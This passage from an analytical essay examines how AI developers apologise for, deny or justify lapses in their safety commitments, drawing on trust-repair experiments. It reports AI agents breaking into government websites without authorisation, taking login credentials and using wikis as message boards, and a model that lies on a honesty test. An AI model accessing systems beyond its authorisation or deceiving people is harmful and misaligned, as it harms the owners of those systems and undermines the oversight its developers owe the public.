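Case studies have the opposite weakness. They deal with real companies and real anger, but the scholar who analyses a response often also decides whether it succeeded, based on press coverage, polls or sales. A review that pools these verdicts can't correct for companies choosing their own responses. A firm with a small, fixable problem can apologise at less risk, and may then recover because the problem was small. *Repairing an organization's image in times of crises*, a meta-analysis of image repair studies, begins by noting that the basic question of which strategy a company should use when is still open.

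The field has also looked mainly at whether a response protects the organisation's reputation. Kim, Avery and Lariscy (2011), in *Reputation Repair at the Expense of Providing Instructing and Adjusting Information*, analysed 51 crisis communication articles and found a prevalent focus on restoring an image or managing a reputation. A response can repair a reputation while giving the people affected little of the information they need.

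Three linked 1994 studies of California's cattle industry examined legitimacy instead. The first found that, after controversial events, the industry's spokespeople combined an acknowledgement or a denial with either institutional or technical content. Institutional content referred to widely accepted norms and procedures, and technical content referred to how the work was done. The other two studies tested which of these accounts protected the industry's legitimacy.

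The table applies the four combinations to a developer that has released a model without its safety report. The statements are invented.

| | Cites accepted norms and procedures | Cites technical features |
|---|---|---|
| **Acknowledges** | "We released the model without its report. Our outside auditor reviews every such lapse and will publish its findings." | "We released the model without its report. Our filters block almost all dangerous requests." |
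| **Denies** | "No report was due. We follow the same reporting rules as everyone else in the industry." | "No report was due. The model is barely more capable than the last one." |

Acknowledgements did better than denials, and institutional content did better than technical content. Accounts that combined an acknowledgement with institutional content did better than accounts with only one of them. The explanation draws on two theories. One holds that people protect their standing by explaining themselves after an embarrassing event, and the other that organisations look legitimate when they adopt practices that others already accept. An acknowledgement shows that the spokesperson has taken the complaint seriously, and an accepted procedure gives the audience something to rely on besides the spokesperson's word.

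These results support admission more than apology, since a spokesperson can acknowledge an event and then justify it. They also depended on how the audience saw the controversy, how much it knew about the subject and what response it expected. A safety researcher might well prefer the technical answer. AI developers also have few settled industry procedures to cite. An outside auditor reassures only people who already accept that such auditors are competent and independent.

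### Telling people first

An admission should count for more when nobody has forced it. Crisis researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own fault before a journalist, regulator or victim does. Coming forward ought to make people more confident in the fix, because it shows that the company looks for its own mistakes and doesn't only admit what it can no longer hide.

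Yang and Chuenterawong set out Keith Hearit's criteria for an ethical corporate apology, which include being truthful, sincere, voluntary and timely, and addressing everyone with a stake in the matter. A company can meet some of these criteria and badly miss others. For example, a company that tells the public before it tells the organisation it has harmed is acting voluntarily but at the victim's expense.

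### Two admissions from 2024

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause allowing it to do so should never have existed, and that he hadn't known about it but should have. He added that OpenAI was already correcting the paperwork. Days later Vox published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI wide powers over that equity. OpenAI then released former employees from the non-disparagement terms, except where the terms bound both sides.

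Exit agreements can stop people who leave over safety from saying why, but they are not a safety commitment. The case mainly shows how an excuse can weaken an apology. Altman accepted responsibility and offered a repair, which Lewicki ranks as the two most valuable parts of an apology, but he also said that he had not known, and the documents cast doubt on that excuse. A plain admission would have given reporters less to disprove. The repair withstood scrutiny better because former employees could check whether OpenAI had released them from the agreements.

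In October 2024, when Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments, it also disclosed where it had fallen short of the old one. It had finished a set of evaluations three days late, and it had been unclear about where to record changes to its tests. In some evaluations, it had not used standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

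Outsiders would have struggled to discover most of this, so Anthropic's disclosure was voluntary in a way that Altman's apology was not. It showed that Anthropic checked its own compliance closely enough to notice a three-day delay. But the disclosure did Anthropic little harm, so it couldn't show whether the company would be as frank about a lapse that embarrassed it or held up a release. Anthropic also published the admission with a new policy, which meant it was correcting its conduct and rewriting its rules at the same time.

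### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's admissions in 2026 concerned much more serious events, but these weren't necessarily broken commitments. A company doesn't necessarily breach a published safety commitment when its agent breaks into a website, or when it is slow to report the incident.

OpenAI's public disclosures began under pressure. On 5 September, after Reuters had reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki, the company admitted that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards and agreed that such incidents called for more transparency (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026, *In transparency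 push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

By then OpenAI had known for at least a month about a break-in at Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards hacked into a Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing old training and evaluation runs. OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later.

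The e-mail went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. So OpenAI was responsible for the longest parts of the delay, though not all of it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September. He called the incident "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*) and complained about the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI did not tell another affected agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, until 24 September, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

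The company apologised four days after that. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admitted both the unauthorised access and the poor response, and on 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, reported his testimony. Set against Lewicki's components, in the order of their value, the apology was close to complete:

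| Component | What OpenAI offered |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement of responsibility | "We should have handled our responsibilities better." |
| Offer of repair | Immediate notice of breaches, a review of agent testing back to November 2025, more monitoring during training, a task force of outside experts, and credits from a cyber-defence fund |
| Regret (tied third) | "We are sorry." |
| Explanation (tied third) | The breaches were accidental and happened while OpenAI was evaluating a model |
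| Repentance (tied third) | It had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" |
| Request for forgiveness | Kwon came closest when he spoke of work to "rebuild trust" |

OpenAI also used other strategies. Kwon minimised the breaches by calling them "not super sophisticated". OpenAI's post described "a new kind of cyber incident", which suggests that nobody could have been ready for it. That is a weak excuse for the 29-day delay, because the duty to warn the owner of a hacked system isn't new. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that his company would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner".

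A company that informs people early will also get some things wrong. OpenAI said in its first e-mail that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but Stanciuc later reported that the model had taken login credentials from the Medicare service. A developer that follows Kwon's advice to share partial information will have to correct itself in public, and people who don't know the first version was provisional may mistake the correction for a second offence.

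OpenAI also could not simply have announced the breach as soon as it found it, because the vulnerability belonged to somebody else, who needed time to confirm and repair it. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that the company would go public before they were ready. In a case like this, stealing thunder means telling the victim at once and the public soon afterwards. If OpenAI had done so, it could have given an acknowledgement that cited an accepted procedure, the kind of account that worked for the cattle industry.

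It is hard to tell how well the apology worked. Pearlman thought Kwon's seniority showed OpenAI was serious about repairing relations, but that the apology got less attention because Altman was absent. She warned that the public might hear only "a succession of apologies". The government set up a task force, and Information Age expects the breach to strengthen the case for AI safety legislation in 2027. A JWS Research survey found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, but it dates from August, before the public knew of the breach, so it doesn't measure the apology's effect.

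By the start of October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company published four further cases on 16 October. It rated two of them critical, yet had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. People who trust OpenAI will take these disclosures as evidence that the promised review is working, while others will wonder what else is in the old logs.

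Sometimes a company can't undo the harm, and a fix can only protect other people. OpenAI banned a user's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and in February 2026 that user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman wrote to residents in April that he was "deeply sorry" and that "words can never be enough". OpenAI also told a Canadian minister that it had since found a second account, and promised to get better at detecting repeat offenders. It lowered its threshold for reporting users to the police. All the changes were voluntary, as The Next Web (2026) pointed out, so the people they are meant to protect have to take the company's word for them.

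### Lawsuits and confirmed guilt

Lawyers often object to admitting fault because an apology can become evidence. Yang and Chuenterawong note that American companies hesitate to apologise for fear of litigation, whereas in collectivist cultures an apology more often signals concern without admitting guilt. They compared 40 American and 40 Korean corporate apologies. The American ones more often evaded responsibility or played down the offence, and the Korean ones more often promised corrective action. Fear of lawsuits would explain the American pattern, but so might many other differences between the two countries. They also used a convenience sample, drawn from a Google image search.

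A common compromise is to express sympathy without admitting fault. If Lewicki and colleagues are right, admitting fault is the most valuable part of an apology and offering a repair is the second. A company under legal pressure would therefore do better to announce a repair than to offer only sympathy, as the makers of Tylenol did without accepting any blame.

The legal risk also varies with the kind of failure. A broken voluntary promise carries no penalty of its own and may injure nobody, whereas a break-in has a victim. Investors or consumer regulators could still argue that a company misled people by breaking its promise. OpenAI nevertheless wrote that its models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not authorised to", a plain admission that a plaintiff could use. Kwon used the word "accidental", which left room for a defence based on lack of intent.

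The other half of the objection is that an admission settles a question that listeners might have left open. In some experiments denial has worked better than apology for this reason, particularly when the charge was dishonesty. How much this matters depends on what people can already see. Anyone can check whether a safety report is on a company's website, so a developer that admits it is missing reveals little. If staff skipped a test that outsiders never see, the admission tells outsiders about a lapse they didn't know of. The company then has to weigh the damage from admitting it against the chance that an employee or a journalist will reveal it later, when the company will also be accused of staying silent for months.

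### What the view predicts for AI developers

If the view is right, a developer that has skipped a safety report should keep more trust by saying "we broke our policy, and the report will be online on Friday" than by calling the model a minor update. The advantage should be greatest when the lapse looks like carelessness and outsiders can check the fix. It should shrink with each repeated lapse, because c falls whenever listeners see a promised fix fail.

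The developer will probably also do better if it reports a lapse before anyone else does, as long as it tells those affected first. A researcher could test this by describing the same lapse and apology to everyone and varying only who revealed the lapse and how long the company had known about it.

This view is much less useful to a company that has revised a commitment on purpose. The company usually thinks the new text is better, so it sees no fault to admit in the change itself and nothing to correct. It can apologise for overselling the old promise, but the people who relied on that promise get no remedy unless the company restores it or replaces it with something equally firm.

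## The case for disputing the charge or saying little

A developer that believes it kept its word has nothing to apologise for. Its critics may have the facts wrong, or they may read a loosely worded commitment more strictly than the company does. If the company apologises, it confirms a breach that nobody had shown and accepts the critics' reading, which they can hold it to next time. A company that has to answer before it knows what happened also has reason to say little, because its answer may turn out to be wrong. For example, later reporting contradicted OpenAI's first e-mail to Australian officials.

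A developer can also deny the charge, or decline to confirm or deny it, which researchers call reticence. Under situational crisis communication theory, denial is appropriate only against rumours and challenges. Experiments on trust support using denial much more widely, and in some of them it helps people who are guilty.

### A job candidate accused of filing a false tax return

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) compared apology with denial in two experiments. In the first, 200 students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a filmed interview. The recruiter told the candidate that her references said she had filed an incorrect tax return. Lewicki and colleagues later used the same offence in their apology experiments. Some participants heard that she hadn't known the tax rules (a competence violation), and others heard that she had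 done it on purpose (an integrity violation). In both cases, the recruiter had only hearsay as evidence. The candidate then either took responsibility, apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, or denied the charge and blamed office politics at her old firm.

The accusation alone did a lot of damage. In a pilot study with 71 other students, ratings of her integrity fell from 5.1 to 2.1 out of 7 among those who heard the charge of deliberate misfiling.

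The second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling. After the interview, participants read that the state accountancy board had investigated and found her either guilty or innocent. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments, on seven-point scales.

| Accusation | Response | Integrity, unproven | Integrity, guilty | Integrity, cleared | Hiring, unproven | Hiring, guilty | Hiring, cleared |
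|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 5.34 | 4.56 | 4.21 | 5.20 |
| Didn't know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 5.07 | 4.22 | 2.85 | 5.31 |
| Did it on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.39 | 3.57 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Did it on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 5.30 | 4.45 | 2.82 | 5.67 |

While the charge was unproven, apology worked better when the accusation was a lack of knowledge, and denial worked better when it was dishonesty. This pattern was strongest in ratings of the job candidate's integrity. It also appeared in the hiring ratings, though apology's advantage there was small. It did not appear in ratings of her competence. Neither response fully restored trust to its level before the accusation.

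### Why one dishonest act counts for so much

Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people judge skill and honesty from single acts. Most people assume that a skilled person can have a bad day but that an unskilled person can't produce excellent work by luck, so they treat one success as good evidence of skill and one failure as weak evidence against it. They expect a dishonest person to behave well often, especially when somebody is watching, so one honest act proves little to them. But they expect an honest person never to cheat, so one dishonest act seems conclusive. In the researchers' example, people regard someone as a home-run hitter after a single home run, even if the player strikes out afterwards, and regard someone as an embezzler for years after a single embezzlement.

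An apology admits the act and promises to do better. This helps a speaker who made a mistake, because the admission does little damage and the promise is valuable. A speaker who deceived people is badly damaged by the admission and gains almost nothing from the promise, since a dishonest person would make it too. Denial avoids the admission but gives up the promise, so it is the better strategy only after a deception.

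The formula in the previous section measures an apology by how much it lowers the expected chance of a repeat. This formula fits mistakes better than deceptions, because listeners who have concluded that a company is dishonest have almost no confidence in any fix it announces.

### When the truth comes out

The best evidence for this view comes from ratings of a candidate who was accused of deliberate misfiling and later cleared. Participants rated her integrity at 3.39 if she had apologised and 5.30 if she had denied the charge. The official finding of innocence did not outweigh her confession, and it also made the confession look like a lie.

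Denial lost its advantage when the candidate was guilty, and confession did better, at least for hiring. Participants were much less willing to hire a guilty candidate who had denied deliberate misfiling (2.82) than one who had confessed (4.07). However, they rated her integrity almost the same in both cases. She had already lost her reputation for honesty, so the extra lie barely lowered that rating. Kim and colleagues call this an irrational reward for false denials and suggest that managers punish such denials more heavily.

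These averages allow a rough estimate of when a guilty person gains by denying a charge of dishonesty. Let p be the chance that proof emerges. The expected hiring ratings are then

denial: 4.45 × (1 − p) + 2.82 × p

apology: 3.57 × (1 − p) + 4.07 × p

Denial and apology do equally well when p is about 0.41. Denial does better below that and apology does better above it. For a competence charge, apology does better at every value of p. The calculation combines two separate samples and relies on a scenario about one fictional accountant, so the 41% figure is too unreliable to plan around. But it shows how much the case for denial depends on what outsiders will eventually be able to prove.

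### A company accused of bribery

Findings about a job candidate may not apply to companies, and earlier experiments with companies had mostly favoured apology. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, note that these experiments mainly used accidents such as plane crashes and faulty products, which are closer to failures of competence. The experiments also tended to measure reputation rather than trust.

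Fuoli and colleagues invented a Swedish energy company, Renergi, and had 282 students at Lund University read newspaper articles accusing it of bribing foreign officials. In the weak-evidence version, the investigation was still under way and the alleged recipients denied taking money. In the strong-evidence version, hidden-camera footage showed an Indian official accepting a bribe from a Renergi executive, and the article included a still from it. In the scenario, Renergi responded two days later by either admitting the bribery and apologising or calling the allegations "groundless".

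When the evidence was weak, denial scored higher than apology on every measure. Participants rated Renergi's integrity at 3.59 out of 7 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology, and their willingness to rely on the company at 3.14 and 2.42. The researchers had expected the footage to reverse this, but denial still scored higher on integrity (3.16 to 2.43) and on benevolence, or how much the company seemed to care about other people. The two responses scored about the same on ability and on willingness to rely on the company.

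The footage may not have been strong enough to test the prediction. Participants rated the strength of the evidence at 4.84 out of 7 on average, whereas conclusive evidence should have scored 6 or more. Renergi also gave no reasons for its denial, so readers had no argument to criticize. Swedes tend to trust their courts and may have assumed that a guilty company wouldn't dare to lie. Even the best integrity rating, 3.59, was below the middle of the scale, so readers of the denial still leaned towards doubting Renergi's honesty.

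The study also measured only first reactions. A company usually has to stand by its denial for months while journalists and regulators keep investigating, and strong evidence can become conclusive in that time. Fuoli and colleagues note that case research on long recoveries supports openness, and they say companies should never lie, whatever the short-term gain.

### Declining to confirm or deny

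Reticence did poorly in *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007), though it seems a sensible compromise for a company that doesn't yet know the facts or can't discuss them. The first experiment reused the accountant's interview with 102 business students and added a third version, in which she refused to say whether the accusation was true because the details were confidential. When she was accused of dishonesty, participants rated their likelihood of hiring her at 3.29 after reticence, 4.29 after denial and 3.06 after apology. Reticence did about as badly as denial when the charge was ignorance.

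The second experiment is the closest of these studies to a broken corporate commitment. Its 241 participants, students in Singapore, saw news clips in which a chief executive asked his staff to take a pay cut of about 10% and promised to give up preferred stock worth a similar share of his own pay. The staff agreed, partly because of that promise. A month later, a newspaper reported that he had received the stock anyway because his contract didn't allow the company to take it back. Some participants read that he had known about this contract term when he made the promise, and others read that he hadn't.

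| Whitfield's response | Knew: integrity | Knew: willingness to rely on him | Didn't know: integrity | Didn't know: willingness to rely on him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 2.27 | 2.39 | 4.70 | 3.70 |
| Denial | 2.81 | 2.83 | 3.99 | 3.43 |
| Reticence | 2.49 | 2.82 | 3.60 | 3.03 |

If people thought Whitfield had made an honest mistake, they rated his integrity more than a point lower when he was reticent than when he apologized. If they thought he had known, reticence worked about as well as denial, but no response helped him much. Whether he had known mattered far more than what he said, so it is important to find out whether people see a dropped safety commitment as a mistake or as bad faith.

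Ferrin and colleagues suggest that reticence fails because people tend to believe a claim when they first encounter it and reject it only if something prompts them to. They therefore keep believing an accusation unless the accused contradicts it or offers some hope of improvement, and reticence does neither. Participants rated Whitfield's refusal to comment as slightly more legitimate than not, but they didn't suspend judgement as he had asked.

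### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

The accountant, Renergi and Whitfield all denied a fact. AI developers more often accept the facts and deny that a rule applied to them. Listeners may find this easier to believe because the developer isn't accusing anyone of lying, but they can also check the denial against the text of the rule.

OpenAI used this defence in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies its models, and researchers accused it of lowering its standards. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and that OpenAI therefore wouldn't publish a system card for it (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

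OpenAI's reply depends on the word "frontier", which has no fixed meaning. GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models at programming, so a critic could reasonably call it a frontier model. But a model can lead on one skill without being more dangerous overall. OpenAI also weakened its defence by updating its safety framework the day after the release. The Decoder reported that the company planned to publish its reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model, apparently with no exception for less advanced ones.

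OpenAI kept to its position when it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later. According to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model's safety considerations were substantial but different from those of frontier models. The company also opened a public web page for safety test results, and VentureBeat reported some of GPT-4.1's scores. The model scored 0.96 for resisting human-written attempts to break its safeguards but only 0.23 on an academic test of the same kind. According to the encyclopaedia article *GPT 4.1*, two outside teams found evidence that the model could be more misaligned than its predecessor, GPT-4o. Their findings make the missing system card look less trivial, though they don't prove that OpenAI was obliged to publish one.

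Sometimes even a company's own staff can't tell whether an accusation is fair. In the week of GPT-4.1's release, a former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". In those conditions, a spokesperson can sincerely deny a breach that did happen.

### Google's two answers about Deep Think

Google was criticized in 2025 for publishing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late. A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published any.

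Gallagher gives the group's account of the exchange in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations still applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had also run further safety evaluations, which "confirm that the model was safe to launch". The first answer implies that no new evaluations were required, while the second implies that Google ran them anyway but hadn't published them.

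A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If so, Google's first answer was false and stood for seven days. The inference is plausible but unconfirmed, and it comes from the group that made the accusation. The report that Google eventually published also covers the newer model, so it is unclear what Google had tested before the Deep Think update.

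### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

A dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex has higher stakes because it involves a law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI released the model on 5 February and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the first model to get that rating. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the charge and the reply.

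The Midas Project argued that the rating triggered a requirement for safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. The company replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations".

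OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains wording that supports each side. One column of a table describes the harm that a High-rated model could do and includes the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability." The next column lists the safeguards that OpenAI will require. It includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy.

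OpenAI can answer that the framework calls these safeguards "risk-specific", so a model that doesn't pose the risk doesn't need them. A separate entry also requires a misalignment report for models with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any area. That entry would add little for cybersecurity if the High rating were enough on its own. The critics' reading is still more natural, because OpenAI could have written the condition beside the requirement if it wanted one. The requirement also covers use inside OpenAI, where outsiders can't see what safeguards were running.

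The factual half of OpenAI's defence is weaker. The company admits it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI instead published its clarification with the model, in a safety report that explained why the stricter reading didn't apply. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote of the criteria that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

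Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did take other precautions, holding back full programming access and limiting the riskiest cybersecurity uses to vetted professionals. These measures protect against people misusing the model, which is separate from misalignment in the framework.

The denial affected Fortune's coverage. Nolan notes that the magazine changed its headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and moved the company's statement higher in the story. OpenAI would not have gotten these changes by saying little or by apologizing, which would have confirmed the original headline.

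SB 53 also changes the legal risks of each response. An admission could support a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a maximum that Gallagher considers far too small to deter OpenAI. But the law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, so a false denial could itself be a violation. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer reticence, which Ferrin and colleagues found did little to repair trust.

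No public ruling has settled the dispute. In February, the California Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation. The Attorney General has since announced an investigation of OpenAI, but it concerns a hack by the company's agents in July, Mission Local reports. In August, OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI now says that it monitors all agentic uses of its Astra model for misalignment, including during training. This partly meets the critics' demands, without OpenAI conceding that the old text required it.

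### xAI's silence

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers the nearest thing to a case of saying nothing. It had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework. In February 2025 it released a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and it then let a May deadline for the finished version pass without comment. The fuller version came out in August, six months after the company's original deadline by Gallagher's count. In July, between the missed deadline and the finished framework, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that the company claimed to have run its own evaluations but gave no details.

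Complete silence differs from the reticence that Ferrin and colleagues tested, since both the accountant and Whitfield gave a reason for not answering. The researchers' explanation suggests that silence should do no better, because it also leaves the accusation uncontradicted. xAI had little to protect by staying quiet. Anyone could see the document was missing, and the company could have said when to expect it without admitting anything new. It may have judged, perhaps correctly, that few of its customers were paying attention to the date.

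The finished framework then gave critics a precise limit to check, because it barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. OpenAI made the same kind of denial about GPT-4.1, but xAI's is much harder to defend against a published number. Gallagher adds that the limit may matter more for a coding model that acts on its own than for a chatbot. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit, at 49%.

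### How long a denial can last

The experiments and the AI cases both suggest that a denial should stay credible while the wording of a commitment is ambiguous or outsiders can't see what the company did, but fail once the text and the facts are both public. OpenAI can keep saying that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model as long as there is no agreed definition of one. A developer that promised a report "with every new model" can't make a similar denial, because critics can check its website for the report.

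The defense that a rule was unclear protects a developer less each time the developer uses it. People will expect the developer to clarify the rule, and the next dispute will then be about the facts. If the developer leaves the rule vague, people have some reason to suspect that it prefers the rule that way, since it wrote the rule. Critics can then add a charge of dishonesty to the original complaint and quote the developer's own text as evidence.

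## The case for giving reasons

A company that changes a safety promise on purpose can't honestly deny the change, and it rarely thinks it has anything to apologise for. But it can explain its reasons, and supporters of this approach think most people will accept the change if those reasons are good enough.

The case for giving reasons is strongest when a promise has stopped serving its purpose. Suppose that in 2023 a developer promised to hold back any model that could pass a certain biology exam. Three years later, every model on the market passes it, and specialists agree that the exam measures textbook knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. If the developer keeps its word, it has to withdraw its models and nobody is any safer. People often release each other from promises like this if they hear about the problem early and believe the reason. Punishing every revision would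 also lead companies to promise as little as possible.

Most of the research supports giving reasons, but only if the audience finds them adequate. An inadequate reason can do more harm than silence.

### Excuses and justifications at work

The broadest evidence comes from workplaces. *To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003), a meta-analysis of 54 independent samples, found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and whether they then cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. Explanations helped most after bad outcomes, and excuses helped more than justifications.

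Employees were about 43% less likely to retaliate after an unpleasant decision if they got an adequate explanation, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, a trade-press summary of a Reuters Health report on the study. The summary gives no baseline, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Shaw and colleagues explain the advantage of excuses over justifications with fairness theory, which holds that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what might have happened. A good excuse shows that nothing else was feasible, which leaves listeners no better alternative to compare with. A speaker who offers a justification admits to having had a choice, and listeners can decide that it was a bad one.

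*How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005) reviews what makes an explanation adequate. In experiments, Jerald Greenberg found that detailed reasons worked better than thin ones, that visible concern for the listener also helped, and that the two effects were additive. In other experiments, observers who read an inadequate excuse for a diversity policy thought the policy less fair than observers who read no explanation did. People who got bad news with a polite message or an apology, but nothing of substance, suspected manipulation more than people who got no message.

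But much of the field evidence has a weakness. Researchers usually asked employees both whether a decision had been adequately explained and how fair it was, then compared the answers. Employees who already trust their managers may rate both highly. A survey of nurses in a reorganised hospital, which Bobocel and Zdaniuk also describe, suggests this happens. The nurses believed management's reasons more readily if they already had a good relationship with the hospital and if their colleagues believed those reasons.

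Excuses don't always work best. In a study of companies answering customers' complaints, explanations that accepted responsibility did better than those that denied it, and an apology combined with a justification did better than either alone. *Explanations*, a study of service failures, found that apologies and excuses satisfied customers more than justifications did, but only when customers thought the explanation was good. Dardis and Haigh (2009) found that in a product-harm case, Benoit's strategy of reducing offensiveness, which consists largely of justifications, worked better than his other four strategies. Studies of politicians also tend to find that justifications work better than excuses and denials.

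One likely reason for the disagreement is that an excuse has to fit the facts. A manager can believably blame head office for a pay cut, but a legislator who voted for a bill can hardly claim to have had no choice. The same is true of a company that rewrites its own safety policy, so it may have to justify the change even if a believable excuse would have worked better.

### An earthquake near the shops, or far away

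*To blame or not to blame* (Barton and Mercer, 2005) tested good and bad excuses on 124 financial analysts, who are paid to be sceptical. *Explaining poor financial performance to analysts* (Drake, 2004) describes the design, based on an earlier version of the study with 94 analysts. All the analysts saw the same poor results from a company. One group read no explanation. The other two read that management blamed an earthquake in Turkey, with the epicentre beside the company's shops for one group and far away for the other.

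When the earthquake was close, analysts forecast higher earnings and valued the shares more highly than analysts who had read no explanation. When it was far away, they forecast lower earnings than the no-explanation group and thought investors would demand a higher return. Mercer interpreted this to mean that analysts assume things must be very bad if a company can find no better explanation. The implausible excuse also damaged management's credibility.

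*Poor performance and the value of corporate honesty* (2015) compared companies that blamed themselves for poor results with companies that blamed outside events. Both groups had been doing badly for company-specific reasons, which suggests that the second group's explanation was false. The companies that blamed themselves then began to recover, while the others stayed weak. These findings give outsiders some reason to discount external blame even when it sounds plausible. They don't show that honesty caused the recovery, since managers who understand a problem may be both more willing to admit it and better able to fix it.

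### A president who changes course

Political scientists have more directly studied the reasons leaders give for breaking their word. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (*Backing Out or Backing In?*, 2015) gave 2,226 Americans a scenario in which one country invades another. The US president either threatens to send troops if the attack continues or says that the United States will stay out. The attack continues, and the president either keeps to the original position or abandons it. Some participants also read that the president had changed course because of new information about American interests, and that military experts agreed with the decision.

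| What the president said | What the president did | Approval with no reason given | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | (not tested) |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | (not tested) |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

The president lost 12 points for breaking a promise to stay out, but regained nearly all of them with the new information. The president lost 22 points for abandoning a threat, but with new information ended up more popular than one who had never made the threat. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), who devised the new-information condition, had found a smaller difference in the same direction (39% against 33%), but it was not statistically significant.

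A promise not to release a dangerous model is more like the promise to stay out than like the threat, because it commits the speaker not to do something. If the comparison holds, a developer with a good reason may be forgiven but probably won't be admired. A company also has a harder task than the president in the experiment, because it has to persuade people that the new information exists and that experts agree, whereas participants were told both. In a follow-up, the new information and the experts' agreement each reduced the penalty separately, and the information had a slightly larger effect.

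### When someone suggests another motive

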